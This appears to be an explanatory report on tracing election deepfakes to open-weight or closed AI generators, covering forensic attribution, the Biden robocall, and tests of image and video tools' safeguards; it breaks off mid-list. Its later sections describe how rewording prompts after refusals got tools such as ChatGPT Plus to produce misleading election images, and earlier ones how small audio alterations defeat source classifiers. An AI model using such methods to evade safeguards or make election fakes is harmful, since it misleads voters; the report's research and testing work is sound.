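# Open-weight and closed AI tools in documented election deepfakes

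## How a deepfake is traced to an open or a closed tool

Election deepfakes are AI-generated or AI-altered audio, images and video of people or events, circulated in connection with an election. AI-written text does not count. The tool used may be a commercial service, such as ElevenLabs for voices or Midjourney for pictures, or a model that anyone can download and run at home, such as Stable Diffusion or Flux. Attribution here means identifying the tool. Identifying the person responsible is a separate task, though progress on one often helps with the other.

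People disagree over whether AI developers should publish the weights of their models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and that anyone needs in order to run it. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot recall the copies or stop users from removing their safeguards. Opponents of publishing weights list political fakes among the harms, while supporters reply that closed services produce the same fakes for about a dollar. ElevenLabs, which has an interest in the matter, wrote when it launched a detection tool in 2023 that a company can build and enforce safeguards "which are often lacking in open source models." Weighing these positions requires knowing which tools made the known fakes, and in many cases nobody has publicly established that.

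### Open, closed and the case between

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. A closed tool is a service built on a model that only its provider can run, so users reach it through an account or an app. Stable Diffusion is open-weight, while ElevenLabs' own voice models and Midjourney are closed.

Many people use open-weight models without downloading them. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, ran a website called DreamStudio, where users typed a description and the company's servers made the picture. In August 2024 Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, began producing images with Flux, a model family from the German company Black Forest Labs. An open-weight model is hosted when a company runs it for customers, and that company can refuse a request, log it and close the account, just as the provider of a closed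 tool can. The model is self-hosted when the user runs it on their own or a rented machine, outside the developer's control. Black Forest Labs published the weights of some versions of Flux but sold the strongest one only as a service, so knowing that a fake was made with Flux does not establish that it came from downloadable weights.

News reports that name Stable Diffusion or Flux as the source of a fake often fail to separate three facts: which model family made the file, whose machine the model ran on, and whether a filter restricted what the user could make. The dispute over open weights depends heavily on the last two. A company could have blocked a fake made with Grok, but no company could have blocked one made with Flux on somebody's desktop computer, even though the two images might look identical. The choice of machine does not determine whether there is a filter. A company can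 host a model with hardly any restrictions, and a downloaded model may come with a filter that the user never removes.

### The evidence, from strongest to weakest

The provider's own account records are the best evidence. A closed service typically has a user account, often a payment method, and sometimes the script and the finished file. If the provider can match a circulating clip to a stored generation, the match shows which model, machine and filter were involved. Outsiders seldom see these records, and the company usually says publicly only that it has suspended someone. A company hosting an open-weight model can keep the same records, but when a model is self-hosted, only the user has them. The developer doesn't know the file exists, and a firm that rents out computing power knows its customer but usually not what the customer made. Unless police seize the user's computer, investigators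 have no record of the generation to consult, which is one reason any count of traced cases leans toward closed tools.

An admission by the maker ranks next. It can identify a self-hosted model as well as a closed tool, because the maker knows which model it was, where it ran and what it would not generate. But makers can boast, protect their associates or misremember which software they used, so an admission is most reliable when receipts or messages support it.

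Provenance marks are watermarks or metadata that a generator adds to show where a file came from. Metadata is stored alongside the content and is easy to remove, while a watermark is embedded in the sound or picture itself. In June 2026 ElevenLabs began adding SynthID, a Google DeepMind watermark, to its audio. The company says the watermark survives trimming, speed changes and conversion to another file type. According to the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, OpenAI extended its use of SynthID from images to audio in July 2026 and lets the public check files for the watermark, though not yet video files.

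Finding such a mark is strong evidence of which company's tool made the file, but its absence proves very little. ElevenLabs' help page *Is my audio being watermarked right now?* states that no audio from before June 2026 carries the mark, so the method is useless for voice fakes from the 2024 elections. ElevenLabs also offers other companies' models on its platform, and their output generally has no ElevenLabs watermark. People who host a model themselves control the software that would add the mark. The University of Waterloo's *The promise of watermarking AI content* observes that the creator of the content "needs to cooperate and embed the watermark," which someone making an election fake has a strong reason not to do.

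When nobody discloses which tool was used and no identifying mark survives, investigators turn to forensic classifiers. Generators leave small regularities in their output, such as slightly too much energy in certain frequency bands, and a classifier trained on samples from known generators can match a new clip to one of them. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptible or Not?*, measured how well this works for speech. They made 25,000 clips with ten generators, several of them downloadable models such as XTTS-v2 and F5-TTS, and trained classifiers to identify the source. The best classifier was right 99.7% of the time under familiar conditions and about 86% of the time on a separate collection of speakers and scripts. Its answers hardly changed when the researchers regenerated the clips with different random seeds, so the traces seem to come from the model rather than from a particular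 recording.

The traces are also fragile. The same researchers reduced the audio's precision to 10 bits per sample and added a little noise. Most listeners on a panel of 20 did not notice the change, but the best classifier then failed to identify the source of about 48% of the clips it had previously traced correctly.

In that experiment the right answer was always one of the ten generators, but real investigators can't be sure that the tool they are looking for is on their list. Methods that choose from a fixed list fail on generators missing from it, according to *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes* (2025), and *Anchoring the Unknown* (2026) describes the same limit for the new speech systems that keep appearing. Open-weight models make this problem worse because anyone can modify them. Michigan Public (2024) reported that makers of detectors have to train them on every new audio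 generator on the market. Some researchers now check only whether a suspect clip matches reference samples from one particular system. This doesn't require a complete list, but it can identify the source only if someone already suspects the right system.

Correctly matching a deepfake to a closed tool reveals more than matching it to an open-weight one. Only ElevenLabs runs its voice models, so a match with one of them also identifies the company whose machines and filters were involved. A match with an open-weight model identifies only the model family. Researchers matched images from Operation Overload, a pro-Russian propaganda campaign, to Flux, but those images could have been made on a laptop or through a website.

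It is hard to tell whether material from social media is real, let alone which tool made it. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated in political contexts. The best academic or government detector scored about 75% for images and 74% for video on AUC, a measure where 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect separation of real from fake. Paid commercial detectors generally did better than free ones. The study did not test whether detectors could identify the tool, but the files' low resolution and heavy compression would make that harder too.

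Resemblance to a tool's usual output is the weakest evidence. A picture may have the glossy look associated with Midjourney, or a voice may sound like a particular app. This can suggest where to look, but generators change with each version and users can imitate one tool's style with another. Quality is also a poor guide, since a low-quality fake need not come from a hobbyist's downloaded model. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed a robocall in Joe Biden's voice in January 2024 and judged it a relatively low-quality AI fake, as Fortune (2024) reported, but the evidence points to one of the best-known commercial voice services as its source.

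### The New Hampshire robocall

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters in the state received calls in which a voice like Biden's urged them to save their vote for November. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, puts the total at 9,581 calls. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and commissioned the audio. Emails the FCC obtained show that Kramer sent the script at 8:57 on the morning before the calls and received two finished versions at 10:13.

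The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, not for cloning a voice. A jury acquitted Kramer in 2025 of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. Kramer did not appear in a civil suit brought by the League of Women Voters and three recipients of the call. A magistrate judge's *Report and Recommendation* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2025) proposed $7,500 for each of the three voters, and the court ordered the payment that November. Kramer has refused to pay either the voters or the fine, according to Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* (2025). Liability in the civil and FCC cases did not depend on which tool had made the voice, and a private company and reporters did most of the tracing.

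The company was Pindrop, which sells systems for detecting voice fraud. Its chief executive described the method four days after the calls in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* (Balasubramaniyan, 2024). Pindrop filtered silence and noise out of a 39-second recording and reduced the sound to roughly telephone quality. It then cut the audio into 155 quarter-second segments and scored each one from 0 (synthetic) to 1 (authentic). The score dropped below 0.3 after the first two seconds and stayed there, indicating that the voice was synthetic.

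To identify the tool, Pindrop used a neural network to condense the telltale traces in the audio into a string of numbers it calls a "fakeprint," then compared this with data from 122 text-to-speech (TTS) systems. It reported a 99% likelihood that the source was "ElevenLabs or a TTS system using similar components." An open-weight model with a similar design would also fit that description. Pindrop, which was advertising the software, gave no figure for how often the method names the wrong system, so the 99% is the software's confidence in one match rather than a tested success rate.

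Siwei Lyu, who studies deepfakes at the University at Buffalo, agreed with Pindrop, telling Bloomberg that the call was likely made with ElevenLabs' technology (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024, *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs ... to ban account*). But Lyu based his view on running the recording through ElevenLabs' own speech classifier, which Pindrop had also used to check its result, so the two opinions were less independent than they sounded.

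Better evidence in the same article came from a person familiar with the matter, who said that ElevenLabs had traced the fake to its creator and suspended the account after learning of Pindrop's findings. The source was anonymous and ElevenLabs declined to discuss specific incidents, so this was a secondhand account of the records. CNN later reported that ElevenLabs had said it deactivated the account.

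Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans street magician, then came forward as the maker of the audio. He told NBC News in February that it had taken less than 20 minutes and cost $1. He repeated to CNN that he had used ElevenLabs, and said the process takes "five minutes, ten tops," according to Tolan, de Puy Kamp and Lah, in *How a magician who has never voted found himself at the center*. Carpenter showed the reporters text messages and payment records, including $150 from an account in the name of Kramer's father. These documents link him to the job. The public evidence that he used ElevenLabs is his own word, Pindrop's match and the deactivated account. All three agree, which is enough to treat the case as settled. Few election deepfakes have as much evidence behind them.

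The FCC's order also states that the audio came from ElevenLabs' website. Its footnote for that point cites Pindrop's article and NBC's interview, not account records, so the order relies on evidence that was already public and is not further confirmation of the source.

### How far to trust a classifier

In March 2024, when the tool used to make the recording was already known, the fact-checking site PolitiFact obtained the audio from the New Hampshire attorney general's office and ran it through four free detectors. *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing* (Tuquero, 2024) reports the results, which the table lists alongside earlier attempts with ElevenLabs' classifier.

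| Detector | Recording | Reported by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs classifier | Attorney general's copy | Murphy and colleagues, January | 2% |
| ElevenLabs classifier | Attorney general's copy | Tuquero, March | 2%, "very unlikely" to be ElevenLabs |
| ElevenLabs classifier | Pindrop's cleaned copy | Murphy and colleagues, January | 84% |
| AI or Not | Attorney general's copy | Tuquero, March | "Likely human" |
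| PlayHT | Attorney general's copy | Tuquero, March | Error message |
| DeepFake-O-Meter | Attorney general's copy | Tuquero, March | 69.7% likely AI-made |

ElevenLabs' classifier thus rated the clip as very unlikely to have come from ElevenLabs, although Carpenter had made it with the company's tool. The most likely reason is that investigators at first had only a recording of a phone call. A moderator on the company's support channel said that the classifier could not recognize ElevenLabs audio without the raw file. Pindrop's cleaning evidently restored enough of the signal to raise the score from 2% to 84%. Of PolitiFact's four detectors, the DeepFake-O-Meter from Lyu's laboratory came closest, but it scores whether audio is AI-made and doesn't identify the tool.

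When ElevenLabs launched its classifier, it put the accuracy above 99% for unmodified audio and above 90% after compression or added reverberation, and warned that further processing would lower it. ElevenLabs' documentation page *AI speech classifier* gives 99% precision (the share of positive results that are correct) and 80% recall (the share of ElevenLabs files that the classifier catches), so it misses one in five ElevenLabs files. If an investigator starts with even odds that a clip came from ElevenLabs, and false alarms are very rare, a negative result still leaves about a one-in-six chance that it did. The chance would be higher for a noisy phone recording, but nobody has published the figure needed to calculate it.

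A low score from one classifier is therefore no reason to rule out a closed tool, let alone to conclude that a fake must have come from an open-weight model. A high score deserves more weight, particularly on a clean file, but it needs independent support, which a second person running the same software doesn't provide. In the Biden case, that support came from the account and from Carpenter. Anatoly Kvitnitsky, the chief executive of AI or Not, acknowledged to PolitiFact that confirmation came only when the creator admitted using AI.

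ElevenLabs says its newer detector looks for a watermark first and runs the old classifier if it finds none. The company also says the classifier works only on audio from its older text-to-speech models, so both checks can miss audio that a newer model produced before watermarking began. A negative result on a voice fake from that period is therefore weak evidence that the audio didn't come from ElevenLabs, and it is no evidence that somebody used an open-weight model.

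## Which tools made the known cases

Investigators have linked few election deepfakes to a particular tool. The table sorts the best-known cases by what the public evidence supports. Some entries in the closed group are based on a maker's own account, and others on the result of a single classifier.

| Group | Date | Content | Tool | Evidence for the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | March 2023 | Images of Donald Trump under arrest | Midjourney | Strong: the maker named it |
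| Closed | October–November 2023 | Cloned voices of two politicians in Madhya Pradesh, India | ElevenLabs | Limited: one laboratory's match |
| Closed | December 2023 | Speech in Imran Khan's cloned voice, Pakistan | ElevenLabs | Moderate: a press report on an openly AI-made speech |
| Closed | January 2024 | Robocall in Joe Biden's voice | ElevenLabs | Strong: maker, account and classifier agree |
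| Open-weight | 2023 | Images by Sergio Massa's campaign, Argentina | Stable Diffusion | Strong: detailed report of the campaign's methods |
| Model family known | September 2024–May 2025 | Operation Overload's images of rioting migrants | Flux | Limited: one classifier's match |
| Untraced | September 2023 | Audio of a Slovak party leader discussing vote-rigging | Unknown | None public |
| Untraced | 2023 | Video of Massa apparently using drugs | Unknown | None public |
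| Untraced | January–February 2024 | Video and audio of dead politicians, Tamil Nadu, India | Unknown | The video's maker is known, the software is not |
| Untraced | February 2025 | Operation Overload's cloned voice of a French academic | Unknown | None public |
| Untraced | October 2025 | Video of an Irish presidential candidate withdrawing | Unknown | None public |
| Untraced | 2026 | Most AI-made ads in the US midterms | Unknown | None public |

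### Closed tools

The Trump pictures are the easiest to trace to a tool. In March 2023, when Trump was running for president and expecting an indictment in New York, Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, used Midjourney to make pictures of police officers seizing Trump. Higgins disclosed the tool, but the pictures soon reached people who had not seen his explanation. They count as election deepfakes only because Trump was a candidate, since they concerned a criminal case more than a vote.

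Imran Khan's party was also open about using AI. In December 2023, while Khan, a former prime minister of Pakistan, was in prison, the party played supporters a speech in a clone of his voice ahead of the February election. Party workers made the audio with ElevenLabs' technology, according to *AI Voice Clones Used To Spread Disinformation In Madhya Pradesh 2023 Polls* (Rebelo, 2024). Rebelo mentions this in passing and cites no records, but a party that presents a voice as AI-made has little reason to mislead anyone about the software.

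Rebelo, writing for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, focused on a harder case, in which four doctored videos circulated before the state of Madhya Pradesh voted on November 17, 2023. Three targeted Shivraj Singh Chouhan, the chief minister, from the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), and one targeted Kamal Nath, a former chief minister from the Congress party. Each combined old footage with a cloned voice speaking Hindi. The fake Nath planned to cancel a welfare scheme the BJP had introduced, and the fake Chouhan doubted the BJP's chances. Party workers and supporters shared the clips, but BOOM could not establish who had made them.

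Siwei Lyu's team at Buffalo ran the audio through two detectors, its own and another group's, and both classified it as AI-made. Lyu said the team's method found "many statistical similarities" with speech from ElevenLabs' online system. Loccus.ai, a detection company in Barcelona, agreed that all four clips were very likely AI-made but gave no opinion on which tool made them.

The case for ElevenLabs therefore depends on one laboratory's comparison. Rebelo does not give a score for the match or list the other systems Lyu's team considered, and the clips had already passed through social media. ElevenLabs had not replied to BOOM when the article appeared. In the Biden case, evidence from an account and from the person who made the audio later supported a similar match, but no comparable evidence has emerged in the Madhya Pradesh case. ElevenLabs is the most likely source, but the clips could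 have come from another voice model that leaves similar traces, including a downloadable one.

Interviews that Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues conducted in India in June 2024 for *Generative Propaganda* (2025) provide some circumstantial support. Fact-checkers there said people used ElevenLabs less for voice clones once the company began charging about $1 a month, because the payment tied each user to an identified account. So the service was popular enough in India for fact-checkers to notice the drop, but the interviews don't connect ElevenLabs to these four clips.

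A watermark provides better evidence in a case from Moldova. DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* describes fake Facebook accounts that promoted a pro-Russian party in an ad campaign, with profile pictures that carried the visible watermark of DALL-E 2, a closed image generator from OpenAI. The pictures were portraits of invented people, used to make the accounts look real, so they are a borderline case of election deepfakes.

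DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, also attributes profile pictures in a network linked to the Israeli marketing firm STOIC to Midjourney. It bases this on the same faces recurring with small variations, which Midjourney makes easy to produce. Other generators, including open-weight ones, can also do this, so the attribution is only a reasonable guess.

### Open-weight models

Sergio Massa's 2023 presidential campaign in Argentina made the clearest known use of an open-weight model. According to a New York Times article reprinted by the Deccan Herald, the campaign's engineers and artists fed photographs of Argentine politicians into Stable Diffusion to train their own system. They could then put more than a dozen politicians into almost any scene. They made Soviet-style posters of Massa for the streets of Buenos Aires, and for Halloween they turned Massa's opponent Javier Milei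 and Milei's allies into zombies.

The article includes the prompt for one of the posters, and the prompt spells Massa's name "masssa." People who train Stable Diffusion on a particular face often assign it a made-up word, so the spelling fits the account, though it could be a typing error. The campaign may have run the system on its own computers, on rented ones, or through a company that trains models for customers, so this open-weight model was not necessarily self-hosted.

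Most of the campaign's output was either labeled or obviously fake. The most troubling item was a video in which Milei seemed to recommend viewing children as investments because their organs are valuable. The campaign posted it on an Instagram account for AI content, with a caption attributing it to an AI. When the newspaper showed Massa the video, he said he did not agree with that use. Stable Diffusion does not generate speech, so Milei's voice must have come from another source, which the article does not identify.

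Fakes also targeted Massa. Milei shared what appeared to be AI images of Massa as a Chinese communist leader. Context's *How AI shaped Milei's path to Argentina presidency* describes a doctored video that added Massa's image and voice to existing footage to suggest drug use. No public evidence links the images or the video to a specific tool.

Indian campaign studios are an obvious place to look for more open-weight cases. In *The Era of AI-Generated Election Campaigning is Underway in India*, Shukla (2024) interviewed two studio founders during the 2024 general election and estimated that parties would likely spend more than $50 million on AI campaign material. One founder, Divyendra Singh Jadoun of Polymath Solutions, said that AI content had once taken seven days to make. Jadoun could now make a face-swap video from a single photo in under three minutes, for less than $5. The other founder,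 Senthil Nayagam of Muonium AI, had made a video, shown at a party conference in January 2024, of M. Karunanidhi, a former chief minister of Tamil Nadu who died in 2018. The next month a rival party posted an AI-made audio message in the voice of J. Jayalalithaa, another Tamil Nadu leader, who died in 2016.

Shukla's account does not name the software used for any of this. It can't be inferred from the speed or price either, because both downloadable programs and commercial apps can swap a face from one photo. The tool used for the Karunanidhi video is not public, although its maker is. In the Madhya Pradesh case, the maker is unknown but there is a probable tool.

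Daepp and colleagues found more direct evidence of open models, though they did not name them. They interviewed 37 people in India and 35 in Taiwan, including consultants, influencers, fact-checkers and officials. Technologists described using locally hosted and open-source models to get around restrictions in other AI models, and the researchers add that this helped alternative software spread to less skilled users. But the Indian interviews covered digital communications in general, not only politics, and the paper does not link these models to any particular fake.

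The Massa case alone is a poor guide to how common open-weight fakes are. It is well documented because the campaign was fairly relaxed about its use of AI and let a newspaper see how it worked. Someone who deceived voters with a self-hosted model would have no reason to do that, so such cases are the most likely to be undocumented.

### Operation Overload and Flux

Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, falls between the open and closed groups. It publishes fakes under the names of news outlets, universities and police forces, then emails them to fact-checkers and asks whether they are real, apparently hoping that a debunking will spread them further. The Finnish company CheckFirst and the London nonprofit Reset Tech studied its output from September 2024 to May 2025. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* describes interference in elections and politics in Ukraine, France, Germany, Poland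 and Moldova as central to the campaign.

The researchers ran some of the images through SightEngine, an image analysis tool, which gave a 99% likelihood that they came from Flux. According to Gilbert's WIRED article *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, some of these images supposedly showed Muslim migrants rioting and setting fires in Berlin and Paris. The researchers also produced very similar pictures from prompts with phrases such as "angry Muslim men." The 99% figure is stronger evidence than that resemblance, but like Pindrop's figure, it is only the software's confidence, and no maker or provider has confirmed the result.

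Even a correct match would not show where the model ran. Black Forest Labs told WIRED that its safeguards include provenance metadata. Aleksandra Atanasova, the lead open-source intelligence researcher at Reset Tech, said that the images the team reviewed had no metadata. The operators or a social media platform could have removed it, so its absence does not show that the images came from a downloaded copy. Atanasova also said that the campaign seemed to rely on generators available to everyone, not custom tools, which could mean either a free website or a downloadable model.

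The researchers counted 230 separate items from the campaign between July 2023 and June 2024, and 587 between September 2024 and May 2025. Because the second period was shorter, the monthly rate more than tripled. They attribute the increase to consumer AI tools and found that the campaign had used AI in making most of the newer items. However, the totals include QR codes and fake websites as well as images and videos, and nobody has published a count of the items made with Flux. The increase is evidence that AI tools in general helped the campaign, but it can't be credited to open-weight models specifically.

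Cloned voices probably mattered more than pictures in the German election of February 23, 2025. That month the campaign posted a video on X in which Isabelle Bourdon, a researcher at the University of Montpellier, seemed to urge Germans to riot and to vote for the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD). Bourdon was discussing a science prize in the original footage, which came from the university's YouTube channel.

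The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that tracks extremism and disinformation, reviewed 135 of the campaign's items from the first three months of 2025. Its report *Stolen voices* (2025) found that Germany was the most frequent target and that about 40% of the videos added AI-generated speech to what appeared to be real footage. Neither ISD nor Gilbert identifies the voice tool, so only the campaign's images have been linked to a probable model family.

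### Untraced cases

The tools behind two of the most widely discussed European fakes have not been publicly established. In a recording that spread shortly before Slovakia's election on September 30, 2023, Michal Šimečka, leader of the Progressive Slovakia party, seemed to talk with a journalist about rigging the vote. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. A commercial service or a downloadable model could have produced either fake, so neither supports a claim about open-weight models.

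Ads in the 2026 US midterms are the largest group of cases not traced to a tool. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that monitors political ads, had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI by May. By September 4 it had found 164, with just under $80 million behind them (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported 220 ads and more than $137 million in spending by mid-October, compared with less than $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle. Republican advertisers paid for 81% of the ads and Democrats for 12%. After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) cited a total of $187 million from the journalism institute Poynter.

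These totals cover AI use in general, not only deepfakes. The Wesleyan researchers collect ads that carry an AI disclaimer, ads that the press or the tracking firm AdImpact has reported as AI-made, and ads whose visuals look artificial to their staff. They consider the result an undercount. Their method can establish that an ad contains AI material, but it doesn't identify the tool that made it.

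Disclosure labels tell viewers that an ad contains AI material, but not which product made it. The federal government does not regulate the use of AI in political ads, Dale Leal (2026) notes in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*. Thirty states require some kind of disclaimer, according to Greenwood, and 27% of the ads had one. YouTube's "Altered or synthetic content" notice, which the Texas Tribune (2026) found on a parody of Trump as a baby during the Texas primaries, doesn't identify the product either.

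Some of the ads were deepfakes in the ordinary sense. Citizens for Sanity, a political group, posted six ads that used AI-generated content to mock James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas. In one, a lifelike Talarico called Jesus a "radical feminist." The group did not answer questions from PolitiFact. In January 2026 John Cornyn, another Texas candidate, posted an AI video of Representative Wesley Hunt as a show dog, with no disclosure.

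Many professional ad-makers with large budgets probably buy commercial services, but Massa's campaign, also professional, built its system on Stable Diffusion. Most of these ads therefore can't be classed as open or closed until campaigns or their suppliers disclose what they used.

### What the incident collections record

Several research groups keep lists of political deepfakes, but their published summaries don't sort the cases by tool. The German Marshall Fund (GMF), a US think tank, found 133 deepfakes in 30 countries. Its *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings* mentions an interest in "tools and techniques" but sorts the cases by type of media. Audio appears in 69% of the cases, video in 55% and images in 20%, and many combine types. GMF also notes that many of the fakes first spread through WhatsApp groups instead of public posts, which makes it harder for investigators to find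 an original file.

Purdue University's Political Deepfakes Incidents Database has more detailed records. *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (Walker, Schiff and Schiff, 2023) lists its main fields, including who shared each item, whom it targeted, what harm it depicted and how many people viewed it. None of the listed fields is for the generator, though one records a watermark or label, which could sometimes reveal it. In its first phase, the database also left out audio-only fakes and concentrated on the United States. Those rules would exclude both the New Hampshire robocall and the Slovak recording, and audio was the most common medium in GMF's collection.

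A third count, cited in CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, comes from the International Panel on the Information Environment, a global scientific body. It found 215 incidents across the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024, and the original source was unknown in 46% of them. "Source" here seems to mean the people responsible rather than the tool, since the other categories include foreign actors and paid commercial ones. The share with no known tool is probably higher, because campaigns and studios often put their names to AI content without disclosing the software, while only a few cases, like the one in Madhya Pradesh, have a probable tool and no known maker.

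## What closed tools produce when asked for election fakes

Researchers test a tool's safeguards by asking it for election fakes and counting how often it complies. If a closed tool readily makes a certain kind of fake, someone who wanted one did not need open weights. The results show what testers could get from the tool at the time, not which tool made any real fake, so a high compliance rate for Midjourney is no reason to attribute an untraced picture to it.

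Rates from different tests are hard to compare because some testers count every request a tool accepts, while others count only pictures realistic enough to fool someone. Testers also differ in whether they reword a request after a refusal. The Next Web (2023) reported in July on an early test in which the company Logically asked Midjourney, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion for images supporting stories such as a stolen US election. The three systems accepted more than 85% of the prompts, but DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion produced inferior images, so the share of convincing fakes was probably lower.

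### The March 2024 study of four image tools

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that presses technology companies for stricter moderation, ran a more demanding test in March 2024. Its researchers wrote 40 prompts about that year's US presidential election. Half asked for Trump or Biden in a compromising situation, such as Trump in a jail cell. The other half asked for apparent evidence of fraud or voter intimidation, such as boxes of ballots in a dumpster. They gave every prompt to Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, Microsoft's Image Creator and DreamStudio, the hosted version of Stable Diffusion, for 160 test runs in total.

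Each run had two rounds, the first with the plain request and the second with reworded versions. Three researchers judged the images. They counted a run as a safeguard failure if either round produced an image that matched the basic request, that at least two of them found realistic and free of obvious errors, and that at least two thought could mislead people. When a tool returned several images at once, one that met these criteria was enough.

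The safeguards failed in 41% of the runs. The table gives the rates by tool. CCDH did not publish DreamStudio's rate for candidate images, but it can be calculated from the other two figures.

| Tool | All 40 prompts | 20 prompts about candidates | 20 prompts about voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Image Creator | 38% | 0% | 75% |
| DreamStudio | 35% | 30% | 40% |
| ChatGPT Plus | 28% | 0% | 55% |

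DreamStudio's 35% needs the most careful reading because it is the only figure here for an open-weight model. DreamStudio rarely refused a request. It scored low because many of its pictures contained errors that the raters considered unrealistic, so the figure measures image quality as well as safeguards. A better model behind the same filter would have scored higher. DreamStudio and Image Creator also differ overall by only one prompt, so their order means little.

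ChatGPT Plus produced no realistic images in the first round. The failures behind its 28% figure all came after testers reworded the prompts. Its safeguards would have stopped someone who typed a plain request and gave up, but they were much weaker against someone who kept rewording it.

ChatGPT Plus and Image Creator both blocked every request for an image of a candidate but produced most of the voting scenes. A famous name is probably easier for filters to detect than an anonymous person beside a ballot box. The companies' written rules covered voting scenes too. OpenAI already prohibited using pictures of politicians or ballot boxes to influence the political process, and Microsoft banned deceptive content about "election integrity." Midjourney's rules also barred attempts to influence an election but, unlike OpenAI's, included no general ban on images of politicians.

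CCDH also searched the public channels where Midjourney displays its users' pictures. It found images users had requested with prompts such as "donald trump getting arrested, high quality, paparazzi photo," and pictures of Biden handing money to the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Unlike the test runs, these were real uses of a closed tool. But CCDH did not establish that the pictures had left Midjourney's channels or that anyone had tried to pass them off as real, so they do not count as documented election deepfakes. The search also could not cover images made in private, an option Midjourney reserved for its most expensive plan.

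### Changing filters during the 2024 campaign

Midjourney then pledged to block images of Biden and Trump before the election. CCDH's *Fake Image Factories II* (June 2024) found that the tool still produced misleading images of the two men in 50% of tests. Two months later, Midjourney blocked every request for pictures of either man from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025, *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*). Midjourney may have tightened its filter between the two tests, or CCDH may have tried harder than NewsGuard to get around it.

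Grok had looser rules. CCDH's *Grok AI* (2024) concluded that the chatbot could easily generate misleading images about the US election. In August 2024, Michigan Public reported on Grok's new image generator and noted that ChatGPT Plus refused the same request for a picture of ballot-box stuffing. Grok then ran on Flux, so this compared a closed tool with a hosted open-weight model.

One-off tests like these can miss how much a service changes from month to month. For *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) repeated the same requests every week from early August to the end of November 2024. The Princeton researchers took 200 news headlines about eight politicians, including Trump, Harris and Biden, and used a language model to turn each into two differently worded image prompts. They sent all 400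 prompts to OpenAI's DALL-E 3, Stability AI's Stable Image Core, and StarryAI, which was running a modified version of Stable Diffusion XL. Each service received 7,200 requests over the whole period.

OpenAI blocked 17% of the requests, Stability AI blocked 15% and StarryAI blocked none. OpenAI also automatically rewrote the requests it did not block, and only 1% of the rewritten versions still named a politician. A request for Tim Walz on the campaign trail, for example, became a request for an unnamed male politician. OpenAI's blocking rate therefore understates its safeguards. Stability AI did not remove names, and it blocked almost nothing until two weeks before the vote, when its blocking rate jumped to about 64% overall and 96% for people on the presidential tickets. The extra blocking ended about two weeks after the election, and the researchers found no announced policy change that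 would explain it.

Stability AI appeared to have almost no political filter in September but a strict one on election day. OpenAI often blocked one wording of a request and allowed another with the same meaning.

The Princeton figures measure how often the tools blocked requests, not whether the images would fool anyone. They are not failure rates, because many of the headlines led to harmless pictures, such as a candidate at a rally, which a company might reasonably allow. StarryAI blocked nothing, which confirms that a company can host an open-weight model without any apparent political filter, so a user who wants an unfiltered model does not always need to download one.

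People outside research groups made such requests too. OpenAI said it rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of people on the two major tickets in the month before the 2024 election, according to Greene and colleagues. Many users evidently turned first to a closed tool, but the figure doesn't measure how many wanted to deceive anyone or how many went on to another tool after the refusal.

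### Video and newer image generators

By late 2025, the leading services had largely overcome the quality problem that had lowered DreamStudio's score. OpenAI released the video app Sora 2 on September 30, 2025, and NewsGuard tested it two weeks later with 20 false claims then spreading online. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) report in *OpenAI's Sora* that the app produced videos for 16 of the claims, 11 of them on the first attempt. When Sora refused, the testers reworded the prompt up to twice.

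Three of the claims concerned fraud in Moldova's September 2025 election, including a story about officials ripping up ballots, and Sora made videos for all three. Russian media had already spread these stories, so this part of the test was fairly close to what a propagandist would request. Most of the other claims, such as one about Coca-Cola and the Super Bowl, had nothing to do with elections. NewsGuard also left out six recent claims centered on named officials, because OpenAI's policy was to refuse videos of public figures. The 80% rate therefore applies to false news stories in general, and it would probably have been lower for videos of candidates.

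NewsGuard did include public figures when it tested Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro, released that November. Chomnalez and Rubinson write that the tool made pictures for all 30 false claims on the first attempt, including the nine involving public figures. One picture showed people tampering with a ballot drop box in Arizona. Google's general policy prohibited misleading claims about democratic processes, but the company had no stated rule against depicting politicians.

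The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested the treatment of real people more directly. In October 2025 it asked six generators to show 15 public figures at a protest. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) gives results for five of them:

- Grok allowed all 15 people.
- Meta AI declined only Taylor Swift, although both it and Grok failed to produce a good likeness of Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York.
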